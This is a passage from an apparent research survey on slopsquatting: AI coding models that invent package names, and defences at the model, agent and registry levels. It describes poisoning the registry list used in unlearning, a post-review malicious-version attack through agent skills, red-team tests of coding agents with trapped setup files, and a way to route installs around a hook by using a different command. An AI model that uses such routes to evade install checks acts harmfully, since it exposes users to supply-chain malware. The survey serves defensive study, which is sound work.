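Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but the average rate was still 59.3% with retrieval and 59.9% with self-checking. A few improvements were large. For example, retrieval reduced Gemma-4b's rate for Python from 77.2% to 11.4%. Self-checking tended to work better for the more capable models, such as Llama-8b, whose Python rate fell from 71.4% to 32.5%.

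### Allowing only names on a list

Liu and colleagues' PackMonitor system prevents a model from writing an unlisted package name in an install command. This works because a package registry, unlike most subjects models get wrong, has a complete list of valid answers. The researchers used a list of 706,618 PyPI names.

PackMonitor follows the model's output token by token but doesn't intervene while the model writes explanations or ordinary code. Once the model has written `pip install` in a code block, PackMonitor finds the tokens that could continue at least one name on the list and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The model can end a name only when it matches a complete entry.

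Suppose the list contains only `numpy` and `numba`. After writing `num`, the model must continue with `py` or `ba`.

Searching 700,000 names at every step would be slow, so PackMonitor first turns the list into a deterministic finite automaton, which records which characters can follow each possible beginning of a name. Building the automaton takes about 4.4 seconds, but loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second. With the saved copy, the five models took 7% to 28% longer to answer, an extra 0.06 to 0.58 seconds.

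With PackMonitor, the five models wrote no unlisted names, compared with rates of 3.25% to 8.39% without it. This follows from the design, as long as the program recognises the install command. The models' HumanEval scores didn't change, but this is an easy test to pass because HumanEval asks for short functions that seldom need an install command, so PackMonitor probably rarely intervened.

When PackMonitor blocks an invented name partway through, the model has to finish with a listed name that starts the same way. That package may be useless for the task or malicious, and it will install without an error message. Liu and colleagues checked that the names were on the list, but not whether the packages suited the tasks.

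PackMonitor also needs control over decoding. A company or developer can add it to a model they run, including an open model, but someone who uses a commercial chatbot through its website can't. Its list of packages must be current, or it will block new packages that the user needs. An organisation with private packages would have to add them to the list.

So far, the system covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test it on requirements files or other files that list packages, or in coding agents. They say it could work for other registries if someone supplied the right lists and commands.

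### Editing a small part of the model

Model editing changes a model's behaviour by adjusting a few of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a method called BOUND in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* and tested it on versions of DeepSeek Coder, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers ran each Python prompt five times and kept the prompts that produced an invented package in more than half of the answers. For each edit, they used fifty of these prompts as examples, and they set others aside for testing. BOUND measures how much more likely the model is to give the invented names than the real ones at the start of its answer. It then calculates which five parts of the model affect that difference most. It adds a small set of new weights to each part and leaves the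 original weights unchanged.

Training adjusts the new weights to make the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. The whole edit took less than two minutes on average, and the new weights fit in a 731-kilobyte file.

BOUND cut the average share of invented names from 44.2% to 15.3% on prompts that weren't among the examples. The starting rate was high because the researchers picked prompts that caused trouble. HumanEval scores mostly changed by less than two points, so BOUND avoided the damage that fine-tuning did in 2024.

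Again, the edit mainly helped with lists of packages. In code, it lowered the average share of packages that were invented only from 26.2% to 22.8%. In install commands, it lowered the share from 33.4% to 22.0%. The researchers suggest that invented packages enter code through import lines, which the edit affects less directly.

BOUND needs all three training aims. Without the first, Qwen3's rate of invented names was 0% because it stopped naming packages at all, including real ones. Without the second, the three models' average rate was 56%, higher than before editing. ROME, an older method for changing single facts in a model, cut the share of invented names in Llama 3.1's install commands to zero, but the model also stopped naming valid packages, as happened with Qwen3.

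### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to stop producing something it has learned. Usually the researcher knows in advance what the model should forget, such as a private document. But nobody can list every package name a model might invent. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues get around this by having the model reveal its inventions during training. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats four steps:

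1. The model answers each training prompt several times.
2. A program checks the package names against a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.
4. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues with the new version.

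The third step minimises a weighted sum:

Total loss = 1.0 × loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.0 × loss on all other tokens

The last term preserves the model's ability to write code. An early version left it out, and that ability declined severely. The training also has to go over the same answers several times before collecting new ones. With one pass over each set, the share of invented names stayed at 13.8%, but with 14 passes it fell to 4.0%.

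The researchers compared their method with gradient ascent, a simpler form of unlearning that only makes the invented names less likely. The coding score is the average percentage score over four tests.

| DeepSeek model | Method | Invented share | Coding score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 7B | None | 21.23 | 66.98 |
| 7B | Gradient ascent | 7.20 | 66.95 |
| 7B | Adaptive unlearning | 2.56 | 68.57 |
| 16B | None | 27.75 | 77.40 |
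| 16B | Gradient ascent | 13.75 | 77.35 |
| 16B | Adaptive unlearning | 6.13 | 73.17 |

Adaptive unlearning is clearly better for the 7B model. For the 16B model, it lowers coding ability by about four points. Gradient ascent lowers it by almost nothing but leaves more than twice as many invented names. The researchers suspect that unlearning is harder in the 16B model because it uses only part of its network for each token, but they didn't test this.

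The test was also fairly easy. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 Python prompts and tested on two rewordings of each. The improvement held when the prompts were reworded, but the test didn't measure whether it carries over to new tasks.

They call the method surgical because it changed the models' predictions much more for packages than for ordinary code. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. For the 7B model, it was 0.08 for code and 1.42 for packages. But it was 0.99 for general instructions, so the method also had a large effect on answers that had nothing to do with packages. The coding tests wouldn't show whether those answers got worse.

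### Would these methods help current models?

None of these studies tested a defence on a current commercial model. The models they did test date from 2023 to 2025, and the largest was DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion parameters, in the Rust study. Retrieval lowered its rate of invented names by 1.9 points, and self-checking lowered it by 3.3. Zheng and colleagues also measured GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, but only without defences.

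The newer models in Churilov's test invented 3.6% to 5% of the packages they mentioned, which is close to the best results for small models after retraining. The newer models therefore have less room to improve, and a poorly designed defence could make them worse. Mistral-7b had the lowest starting rate of the models that Djire and colleagues tested, and retrieval raised its average across the four languages from 15.9% to 17.1%.

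Self-checking may work better on strong models, because it relies on what the model knows. When Spracklen and colleagues had models sort real names from invented ones, GPT-4 Turbo did best, with precision and recall of about 90%. They didn't test whether self-checking would make GPT-4 Turbo invent names less often, but a company could test this cheaply, without retraining the model.

### When an attacker has already registered the name

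PackMonitor, BOUND and adaptive unlearning all use registry records to determine which names are real, so they treat an invented name as real once an attacker registers it. With an up-to-date list, PackMonitor would have allowed a model to write `pip install huggingface-cli` in February 2024, because Lanyado's test package was on PyPI by then.

Retrieval has a similar weakness. A search of the whole registry may add an attacker's package to the prompt, since the attacker writes the description being searched. Limiting the search to popular packages, as Spracklen and colleagues did in 2024, makes this harder because the attacker must first make the package popular.

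Registered names can do even more harm during training. If an attacker registers an invented name before the training data is checked, adaptive unlearning treats it as a real package and teaches the model to recommend it more often. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and advise using a copy of the registry's list audited for such registrations.

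A model that has learned to avoid a name will probably continue to avoid it even if an attacker registers it after training. In this respect, retraining is safer than using PackMonitor with a list that updates every day, because PackMonitor would allow the attacker's package once it was on the list.

BOUND partly deals with the problem by counting a package as real only if it was first released before the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. This excludes names that attackers register later, but not older malicious packages that are still on PyPI. It also counts every legitimate package newer than the cutoff as invented, so the training could discourage the model from recommending good new software.

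Limiting the list to reviewed packages would avoid most of these problems, and PackMonitor can already use such a list. Spracklen and colleagues objected in 2024 that these lists need constant checking and updating. A company whose developers use a few hundred packages could manage that, but it would be far harder for the operator of a public chatbot, whose users may need any of the hundreds of thousands of packages on PyPI.

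## Which checks before installation hold up?

Checking that a package exists before installing it, the usual advice about invented packages, does little good because the install command fails anyway when the package doesn't exist. The strongest measures work even if nobody recognises that a package is malicious. An approved list limits what an agent can install, and a sandbox without passwords or open network access limits what an installed package can do.

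### Four situations behind one command

When an agent runs `pip install` with a name from memory, nothing installs if the name is unregistered. If the name is registered, the command succeeds, whether the package is the one the agent meant, a real package that does something else, or an attacker's.

The package `tabula` exists, but models suggest it to people who want to extract tables from PDF files, and the right package for that is `tabula-py`. The mistake is easy to make because code that uses tabula-py imports it as `tabula`. PyPI's *tabula* page describes the package as "Ascii table", and its last release was in November 2012, according to *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence* by the developer Tim Schipper (2026). The old package isn't known to harm anyone, but it breaks programs that need tabula-py. According to tabula-py's *FAQ*, the two packages conflict,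 so users who can't import its PDF reader should uninstall `tabula` first.

The table shows which checks stop or limit each kind of mistake, and when they get in the way of the right package.

| Check | Name is free | Attacker holds it | Real but different package | Blocks the intended package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Yes | No | No | If it is private |
| Age, downloads, author | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | If it is new or obscure |
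| Similarity to known names | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Occasionally |
| Malware database | No | Once listed | No | Rarely |
| Cooldown | No | While it is new | Only if new | While the release is new |
| Approved list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until someone approves it |
| Enforced lockfile | Yes | Unless already recorded | Unless already recorded | Until someone adds it |
| No install scripts | No | Delays the code | No | If it needs a script |
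| Sandbox | No | Limits the damage | No | If it needs blocked access |
| Human review | Yes | If the reviewer looks closely | If the reviewer reads the description | Rarely |

### The one useful moment for an existence check

An existence check takes one web request, and it can help when time passes between writing a name and installing it. Suppose an agent adds an invented name to a project's requirements file on Monday without installing anything. An attacker registers the name on Wednesday, and a colleague installs the project on Friday. A check on Monday would have caught the mistake, but the attacker's package would have passed the same check by Friday.

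The check caught no invented names when Schipper ran it on his own records of routine use. He collected the 121 install commands his coding agents had proposed in August 2026, which contained 34 distinct package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it was his own unpublished package, so the alarm was false. His first script also mistook three ordinary words in the agents' prose, "installation", "both" and "binaries", for package names. All three were registered, so the check wrongly passed them. These results come from only one developer's laptop.

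### Age, downloads and similar names

`tabula` would pass most reputation checks. It is more than 13 years old, and ecosyste.ms' *Projects* page lists 32,992 downloads in a month. Some of those downloads probably come from people who wanted `tabula-py`, so their mistake helps make the package look trustworthy.

Download counts can mislead. Lanyado's empty package collected thousands of downloads a month, and Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, report about 1.77 million in 30 days for `sklearn`, a deprecated placeholder that tells users to install `scikit-learn` instead. An attacker can also pass checks on age, author and repository by waiting, filling in the author field and linking to a tidy repository. Strict thresholds would still catch careless attackers, but they would also block good new packages.

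Comparing a name with well-known packages works best against typosquatting. Most of the invented Python names in the 2024 study were at least three edits from any real package, so a check with a limit of two edits would miss them. It would also miss `tabula`, which is three edits from `tabula-py`. The check would do better on the names that all five of Churilov's models invented, because just over half of those were one edit from a registered package.

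Bagmar and Saraf measured false alarms for a checker that compares names and looks for untrusted sources. It flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, or 0.5%. One was `tomli`, which is one letter longer than `toml`, and both are real. The rate could be higher for less popular packages, which they didn't test.

### Malware databases

Some tools wrap the installer and block any package that appears in a malware database. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) names Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain as examples. These tools cost little and should rarely block a good package.

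Checks for known malicious packages miss any that nobody has caught yet. A hijacked release of a popular package reaches many people at once, so somebody is likely to notice it quickly, but a package under an invented name may have only a few victims a week and can go undetected for longer. Some packages in PhantomRaven's second wave, for example, dated from November 2025, months before Misal and Raj reported them.

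### Two detectors and their false alarms

Two studies from 2026 tried to identify suspicious packages that already exist on PyPI. Neither tested its detector on a set of packages known to be malicious, so their results can't show how many attacks the detectors would stop.

Raj and Sahu's classifier uses eight features of the package's name, such as its length and its distance from popular names. It also uses two features from the package's record, the number of maintainers and whether there is a link to GitHub. These two account for 82% of the classifier's decisions, by Raj and Sahu's measure of importance.

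A much simpler rule, which flags only packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link, did just as well as the classifier. Its average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the classifier. These scores are uncertain because the test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented names per model.

An attacker could probably defeat either version by filling in the record, but Raj and Sahu didn't test that. They also note that the maintainer count in PyPI's public data is usually zero, because PyPI shows maintainers only to a project's administrators. With a count of zero, the simple rule would flag any package without a GitHub link, including legitimate ones.

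The classifier flagged `tabula` with a score of only 0.57, but the flag doesn't distinguish the wrong command, `pip install tabula`, from the correct line of code, `import tabula`. The system has a table of 24 import names that differ from install names, but it uses the table only if PyPI has no package under the import name. This prevents an attacker from registering an import name and using the table to pass the check. It also means that correct code can be flagged whenever somebody has registered the import name.

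Confusion between import names and install names probably explains many of the system's flags. Of the roughly 90 flags for packages that exist on PyPI, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. Ignoring capitalization, all six are the correct import names of well-known packages but the wrong names to install. A detector could avoid the problem by treating install commands and import lines separately.

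Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each warning a probability. Their rule for a recently registered package with no author starts at 30%, and reviewers' decisions then change the estimate:

Estimated probability = (3 + packages confirmed as bad) ÷ (10 + packages reviewed)

If reviewers cleared the first 20 packages, the estimate would fall to 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. The researchers chose the starting value by judgement rather than measurement.

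They tested the detector on 1,734 code samples from six models:

| Detector | Flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Registry lookup only | 225 | 0.956 | 0.881 |
| Registry lookup and package records | 235 | 0.915 | 0.881 |

All ten extra flags counted as false alarms. They came from two real packages requested by name in the prompts. Both had been on PyPI for less than six months and had an empty author field, but one already had 18 releases. Hillah and colleagues found neither package in the malware database they checked, and they don't accuse either of being malicious.

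The test treated every package on PyPI as genuine, so all ten flags had to count as false alarms. It could therefore measure how many false alarms the extra rules raised, but not what they would catch. The detector also wouldn't have blocked either package at the usual cutoff of 50%. A 30% warning only helps if somebody has time to look into it.

Most warnings in everyday work may be false. In 1,134 of the samples, the models did ordinary tasks from a programming benchmark, and after accounting for import names, the researchers found no invented imports. Those tasks mostly call for well-known libraries, so invented imports would be more common in unusual requests.

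### Cooldowns

A cooldown makes the installer refuse releases younger than a set age. Renovate, a program that keeps a project's packages up to date, has offered one since 2019. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that the original purpose was stability. npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break projects that had adopted it immediately.

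The recent cooldowns are a security measure, based on the reasoning that defenders find and remove most malicious versions within hours. According to Willison's list, the JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn added them in September 2025, Python's uv added a convenient version in December, and pip and npm followed in January and February 2026. According to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, pnpm 11 by default waits one day after a version's release before installing it.

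That reasoning applies better to hijacked releases of popular packages than to slopsquatting, where the attacker registers a name and then waits. If a malicious package stays online for 90 days and attracts victims at a steady rate, a seven-day cooldown would prevent about 8% of the installations, and a 30-day cooldown would prevent a third. Lanyado's huggingface-cli package had been online for about three months when he reported its downloads, so a week's delay would have made little difference.

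Cooldowns are also easy to set up incorrectly because the installers use different units. Seven days is 7 in npm, 10,080 (minutes) in pnpm and 604,800 (seconds) in Bun, as the forum user postalcoder points out. A developer who copied npm's number into Bun's settings would get a seven-second delay. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown delayed nothing.

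One study found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, adopted a cooldown in the ten months after it became available. Seven days was the most common choice. But Dependabot updates packages that a project already uses, so its cooldown doesn't stop an agent from adding a new one, which would require a cooldown in the installer.

The main drawback is that security fixes arrive late too. Some installers allow exceptions, and npm added a list of exempt packages in version 11.17.0, according to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

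### Approved lists and lockfiles

An approved list blocks unregistered names, attackers' packages and `tabula`, unless someone has approved the wrong package. A company can enforce the list with a private registry that serves only approved packages. If the installer falls back on the public registry, packages registered under invented names will still install, and the company may also be open to dependency confusion.

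The drawback is that someone has to review requests. Schipper's agents used 34 distinct names in a month, which suggests that a list for one developer or a small team could be short. A team that often tries new libraries would have more requests to review.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint of the package's contents. If someone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. The command `npm ci` installs only what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of packages.

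A lockfile protects against a bad new package only if somebody has to approve changes to it. The ordinary command `npm install`, followed by a new name, adds that package to the lockfile. If an agent runs it with a name that an attacker has registered, every colleague who installs from the lockfile will get the attacker's exact file.

Lockfiles are more useful against packages that change after a review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes such an attack, which the security firm SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. An agent skill includes a harmless script that requires a package without specifying a version. At the time of the review, the package is harmless or doesn't exist. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, and the script downloads it the next time it runs, although nobody has changed the skill. A lockfile would prevent this with very little effort. It would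 also reveal a missing package early, because nobody can record the hash of a file that doesn't exist.

### Install scripts and sandboxes

Blocking install scripts doesn't help against packages that act when a program loads them, like those in the August 2026 npm campaign. In Python, the setting `--only-binary :all:` works much like blocking install scripts, because it makes pip refuse source packages. It would probably have blocked `tabula`, but only because the latest release happens to have no pre-built version. Both settings also break some legitimate packages, which need a script or a source build to work.

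Park recommends installing AI-suggested packages in throwaway sandboxes, which are isolated containers that limit what a program can reach. Park also recommends allowing network traffic only to approved registries and addresses, and logging commands and connections. These limits would have disrupted both PhantomRaven and the August campaign, because the packages in both had to download further code.

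The sandbox should contain no passwords, access tokens or private keys. A malicious package can still read what remains, such as the project's source code, and may be able to send it out through an address on the approved list. If an agent needs a password, for example to test a program against a real database, a temporary one with access only to test data limits the loss.

A sandbox also protects only the environment where the agent works. If the agent adds a malicious package to the project and a colleague accepts the change, the package will later run on the colleague's machine or the company's servers.

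### Human review

Whether a review works depends on what the reviewer checks. At Softjourn, the warning sign was a new repository. The age of `tabula` would have reassured a reviewer, but its two-word description reveals the mistake. It is safer to find the project's official website or repository independently and copy the install command from there, though this can fail if the documentation repeats the error, as the Alibaba README did with huggingface-cli.

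Someone who approves dozens of harmless commands a day may stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask for approval only when an agent wants to add a new package. None of these studies measured how often human reviewers catch a package registered under an invented name.

### How YUL enforces a check

A hook is a program that the agent's software always runs at a fixed point, whatever the model decides. YUL, which Sharma and colleagues built at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, is a hook for the coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode. It works in five steps:

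1. The agent tries to add a package to a project file, or runs an install command that specifies a version.
2. The agent's software sends the proposed change to YUL before carrying it out.
3. YUL looks up each package in its registry.
4. If a package is missing or its version is outdated, YUL blocks the step and returns a message with a correction.
5. The model reads the message and tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt.

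Blocking a missing package at this stage is useful because it keeps the name out of the project file, where it could become a threat if an attacker later registered it. But YUL accepts any package that exists, as long as the version is current. It doesn't check install commands without a version, such as `npm install react`, because they fetch the latest release anyway, so it won't block such a command even if an attacker has registered the package.

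Sharma and colleagues' main test measured how often agents chose outdated package versions. They gave 60 tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ran each task three times with YUL and three times without. Without YUL, Claude Code chose an outdated version of the package in question in 29% of valid runs, and OpenCode did so in 39%. With YUL, Claude Code ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an outdated one, and OpenCode did so in 52 of 54.

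These results don't show how often current agents invent package names. The researchers built the tasks around each registry's most downloaded packages and don't report how many invented ones appeared. They tried an invented name only once, when they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the change. This test shows that YUL can block an invented package, but not how much difference that makes in practice.

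The test also revealed a problem with hook messages. DeepSeek flagged YUL's corrections as a possible attack in 9 of 30 runs with GitHub Actions (GitHub's automation service) and in two runs with Java packages. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and OpenCode presented the message as an ordinary error without showing who wrote it. Claude Opus did not flag the corrections as a possible attack. Claude Code identifies hook messages to the model and instructs it to treat them as if the user had written them.

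### The latest release or an older one?

YUL's rule conflicts with cooldowns. Suppose version 2.4 of a package is a month old and version 2.5 came out two days ago. YUL rejects a project that requires exactly 2.4 because that version is outdated. An installer with a seven-day cooldown blocks 2.5 because it is too new, so the agent can't satisfy both rules with an exact version.

The agent can satisfy both by asking for "2.4 or later". YUL accepts this range because it includes 2.5, and the installer then chooses 2.4. But YUL's message wouldn't lead the agent to this range, since it recommends either the latest version or a range that starts there.

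The conflict matters most when an attacker hijacks a real package. On 31 March 2026, someone used a compromised account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. While npm listed a malicious version as the latest, YUL would have rejected the safe older version and recommended the malicious one.

Sharma and colleagues argue that cooldowns add to the problem by keeping outdated packages in use longer. They cite research in which systems with outdated packages were four times as likely to have security issues. But they also cite an industry figure that the typical package is 278 days behind its latest major version, and a week-long cooldown adds little to that. A better rule for YUL would be to require the newest release that has passed the cooldown, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Neither rule helps much against a slopsquatter who waits, because the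 malicious package can be both several weeks old and the latest version.

### Enforced checks compared with instructions

Developers can also tell the agent to be careful. Bagmar and Saraf tested this with three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, using projects with deliberately unsafe setup files. In one project, the requirements file pointed to an untrusted registry. With no security instruction, the agents never caught this. As the instructions became more specific about package sources, the detection rate rose to 33%, 87% and finally 93%.

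Agents given the same instructions installed the second trap, a package version with a known vulnerability, every time. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it refused the vulnerable version in all ten runs, up from two out of ten before. So instructions can work well, but mainly against the dangers they specifically cover.

Asking for a security review after installation is too late. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious test package in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a security review, the model identified the package all ten times, but the package's code had already run.

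Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a hook that examines `pip install` commands before they run. It checks whether the package exists, how old it is, whether its name resembles a known package's, where it comes from and whether it has known vulnerabilities. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried. It missed an error message that recommended installing a real but unrelated package, but every agent they tested had refused to install it, so a hook and a model's own refusals can each stop attacks that the other misses.

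The score of 10 out of 11 is probably too high, because the researchers built the hook to catch those attacks. None of the 11 attacks used an invented name that an attacker had registered long before and given a convincing record. The hook also reads only the text of `pip install` commands, so an agent that installs packages with `uv sync` bypasses it. An enforced check is more reliable than an instruction, but only for the commands and files it covers.

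### An order of priority for agents that install packages

1. Run the agent in a sandbox with no valuable passwords and with limited network access. This comes first because it still helps when every other check has failed.
2. Let the agent install packages freely only from an approved list or an existing lockfile, and enforce this outside the model. A private registry is more reliable than a hook that reads commands, because it doesn't matter which command the agent uses.
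3. Require a person to approve each new package after reading its description and finding the official install instructions. If the approved list covers routine work, these requests should be infrequent enough to get proper attention.
4. Turn on a malware database, a cooldown and the blocking of install scripts. They are cheap and also protect against hijacked releases of approved packages, but they come after approval because a patient attacker can get past all three.
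5. Use similarity checks and metadata scores to decide which requests need a closer look. Their false alarms make them poor grounds for automatic rejection, and a good score isn't a reason to approve a package.
6. Tell the agent to search for the official project before it fetches anything. This prevents many honest mistakes, but the other protections should still work if the agent ignores it.

A developer without a private registry can still run the agent in a container that holds no passwords and require approval for any command that adds a package.

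## What can registries and marketplaces do?

PyPI and npm already block some names and remove malware, but anyone can still register many of the names that models invent. In spring 2026, reviewers checked a list of names that five models all seemed to invent and found 53 that an outsider could still register. A registry could easily block those 53 names. Blocking every name a model might invent or changing how GitHub addresses work would be much harder.

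### Names that PyPI and npm already withhold

PyPI's *Common questions* page gives reasons a developer may be unable to register a name that no project appears to use. The name may match a module in Python's standard library or be too similar to an existing project's name. Another user may have registered it without publishing anything, or PyPI's administrators may have prohibited it. For example, they prohibit `requirements.txt`, because people who leave the `-r` out of `pip install -r requirements.txt` accidentally request a package with that name. The administrators could prohibit names that AI models invent in the same way.

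PyPI also normalises names, treating `my-package`, `my_package` and `my.package` as the same name. npm doesn't, according to Nesbitt's *typosquatting in package managers* (2025). Normalisation stops only the simplest imitations. In 2017 an attacker published `crossenv` on npm to imitate `cross-env`, and more than 700 machines downloaded it. PyPI's kind of normalisation wouldn't have stopped that, because the attacker's name has no punctuation.

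npm's scopes give stronger protection, since only a scope's owner can publish under it. But they protect only names that begin with a scope somebody owns, and PyPI has no scopes.

Registries also differ in how they handle a package's name after removing malware. npm deletes the package, publishes a harmless placeholder under its name and issues a warning. The placeholder keeps other users from taking the name. According to an older npm incident report, npm didn't publish placeholders at the time for packages it deleted as spam, and after one such deletion other users were able to take over eleven of the names.

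Registries can also put placeholders on legitimate packages by mistake. Socket reported that a bug in npm's tools did this in 2026 to at least 13 packages with one-character names.

PyPI deletes a malicious project and often prohibits its name, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). The ten PyPI names in Churilov's data that once carried malware may therefore not all be prohibited. Outsiders can't easily check, because a prohibited name looks the same to them as a free one, as users complain in *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*. If an owner deletes a harmless project, PyPI lets anyone register the name.

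Blocking registration of an invented name is better than publishing a placeholder package under it. If the name is blocked, the install command still fails, so the developer or agent learns that the name is wrong. With a placeholder, the command succeeds and the program breaks later.

### Removing packages after a report

PyPI's administrators can quarantine a reported project, which stops people from installing it and its owner from changing it. They can reverse a quarantine but not a deletion, so they can act before they are certain. Between August and December 2024, they quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one.

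PyPI now acts quickly on most malware reports. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) says it handled 66% of more than 2,000 reports within four hours and 92% within a day. But those times don't include the period before somebody reports the package, which can be long if the package has few victims.

npm now checks packages earlier. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), announced on 28 July, an automatic scan takes place before anyone can install a new package. npm then publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The scan usually takes about five minutes. It looks for malware, so it can help even if nobody knows that a model invented the name.

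The August 2026 campaign put hundreds of malicious packages on npm soon after the scan was announced, so either the scanner missed them or GitHub hadn't fully switched it on. A scan may also miss packages like PhantomRaven's, which fetched their code from elsewhere.

Having people review every new package would take a lot of work. PyPI gets more than 900 new projects a day, according to *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026). Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 75 hours a day.

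### What PyPI has said about invented names

Neither registry seems to have published a rule specifically about invented names, but PyPI has dealt with at least one case. In June and July 2025, someone used more than 250 new accounts to publish 1,525 empty projects. PyPI's administrators learned of them from a user who said Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that didn't exist. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) calls this slopsquatting and tells users to verify any name a model suggests.

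The administrators suspect that the names came from the commands of popular projects. The name huggingface-cli also came from mistaking a command for a package, and the person behind the accounts could have chosen such names without asking a model. PyPI removed the projects, disabled the accounts and stopped accepting addresses from the email provider the accounts had used. These measures deal with mass registration but wouldn't stop someone who registers a single invented name.

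A registry will probably leave up a single package with a suspicious name if the package is harmless. In the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, users had reported several packages with names close to famous ones. An administrator replied that these weren't malware, and that PyPI leaves most such projects alone until there is a clear sign of abuse. This policy is fair to honest developers whose packages have odd names, but it also lets an attacker hold an invented name with an empty package and add malicious code later.

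### How many of the shared names were open?

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket the names that all five of his models had invented, by his count at the time. He asked which of those names an outsider could register.

Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and found 12 open. Four of the other six were in Ember's scope, one was already a published package, and one was a placeholder. PyPI Security reported that 41 of the PyPI names were open, but didn't say which.

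Churilov has since corrected the list. The npm part now has 16 names, which are Socket's 12 and the four from Ember. The PyPI part fell from 121 names to 88, so nobody outside PyPI knows how many of the 41 are still on it. Three of the 33 names he removed belonged to existing packages and so can't have been open. Even if the other 30 were all among the 41, the list would still have 11 open names.

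PyPI may still want to block some of the names that Churilov removed. Most are correct import names of real packages but are wrong in an install command.

Some names on the list were still open to registration after Churilov reported it, and somebody registered one of them in late July, about three months later.

### Reserving names in advance

Registries could prevent a substantial share of the danger by blocking the names that all five of Churilov's models invented and that are still available. Leaving out Ember's four, the names common to all five models make up 40% of all the invented mentions in his data, though different prompts would produce other names. Blocking only these would address the usual objection to blocking invented names in advance, which is that there are too many. The 2024 study found 76,489 for Python alone. A registry could cheaply repeat Churilov's search for each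 new generation of models.

The other objection is that honest developers may want the names. This is a problem for names that begin with `mcp-`, which developers use for servers that connect AI models to tools. According to Nesbitt's *package name prefixes* (2026), PyPI had two such packages in 2023 and 3,022 by mid-2026, from many publishers. Blocking plausible `mcp-` names would hinder people building real tools. PEP 752, a proposal to let organisations reserve prefixes on PyPI, wouldn't help much either, because no single organisation has a good claim to a prefix that so many people use.

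Churilov's registration data gives a rough idea of how many people would be affected by blocking invented names. People registered 22 of his 1,746 invented PyPI names in about six months, so blocking all 1,746 would have turned away at most 22 people, some of whom may have been attackers. At the same rate, blocking every Python name from the 2024 study would turn away about 960 people in six months. PyPI handled just over 500 requests about project names in all of 2025, so appeals from the people turned away could overwhelm its staff. Blocking only a few dozen names would create almost no extra work.

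Reserving package names is sensible, but the rule needs exceptions. In *Allow nntplib on PyPI*, Matěj wanted to keep developing nntplib, which Python was dropping from its standard library, but PyPI rejected the upload because the name was still reserved. The advice was to email the administrators and ask.

Blocking names that resemble those of popular packages seems less promising. *Reduce Typosquatting Harm via Social Distancing for Top PyPI Packages* (jspeed-meyers, 2021) proposed refusing new names within two edits of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. Of 40 past typosquatting attacks, 18 had used names that close to their targets. An administrator replied that developers like short names, so a similar monitor had been too noisy even for investigations and PyPI had dropped it. The rule would also miss most invented names, because they are more than two edits from any real package.

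Some volunteers have reserved names themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a developer describes registering many `mcp-` names with a friend before attackers could, in a project called SquatGuard. Other users objected that this breaks PyPI's rules against squatting and leaves two strangers to decide who may use the names. One user, who had tried something similar, advised them to ask the administrators to prohibit the names instead.

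That advice is sound, because a volunteer's package removes the error message and requires everyone to trust the volunteer's account. According to one SquatGuard page, its package also tries to clean up the agent's environment, which requires even more trust from someone who installed it by mistake.

A defensive package can help if the intended package is obvious. Nesbitt gives the example of `bundle`, a Ruby package whose only function is to install `bundler`, the tool people meant to ask for. It has 8 million downloads. Many invented names have no obvious counterpart.

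### Using logs of failed lookups

A registry could search its logs of failed requests for the most requested missing names and block anyone from registering them. This would cover every model and coding agent in use, including those researchers haven't tested.

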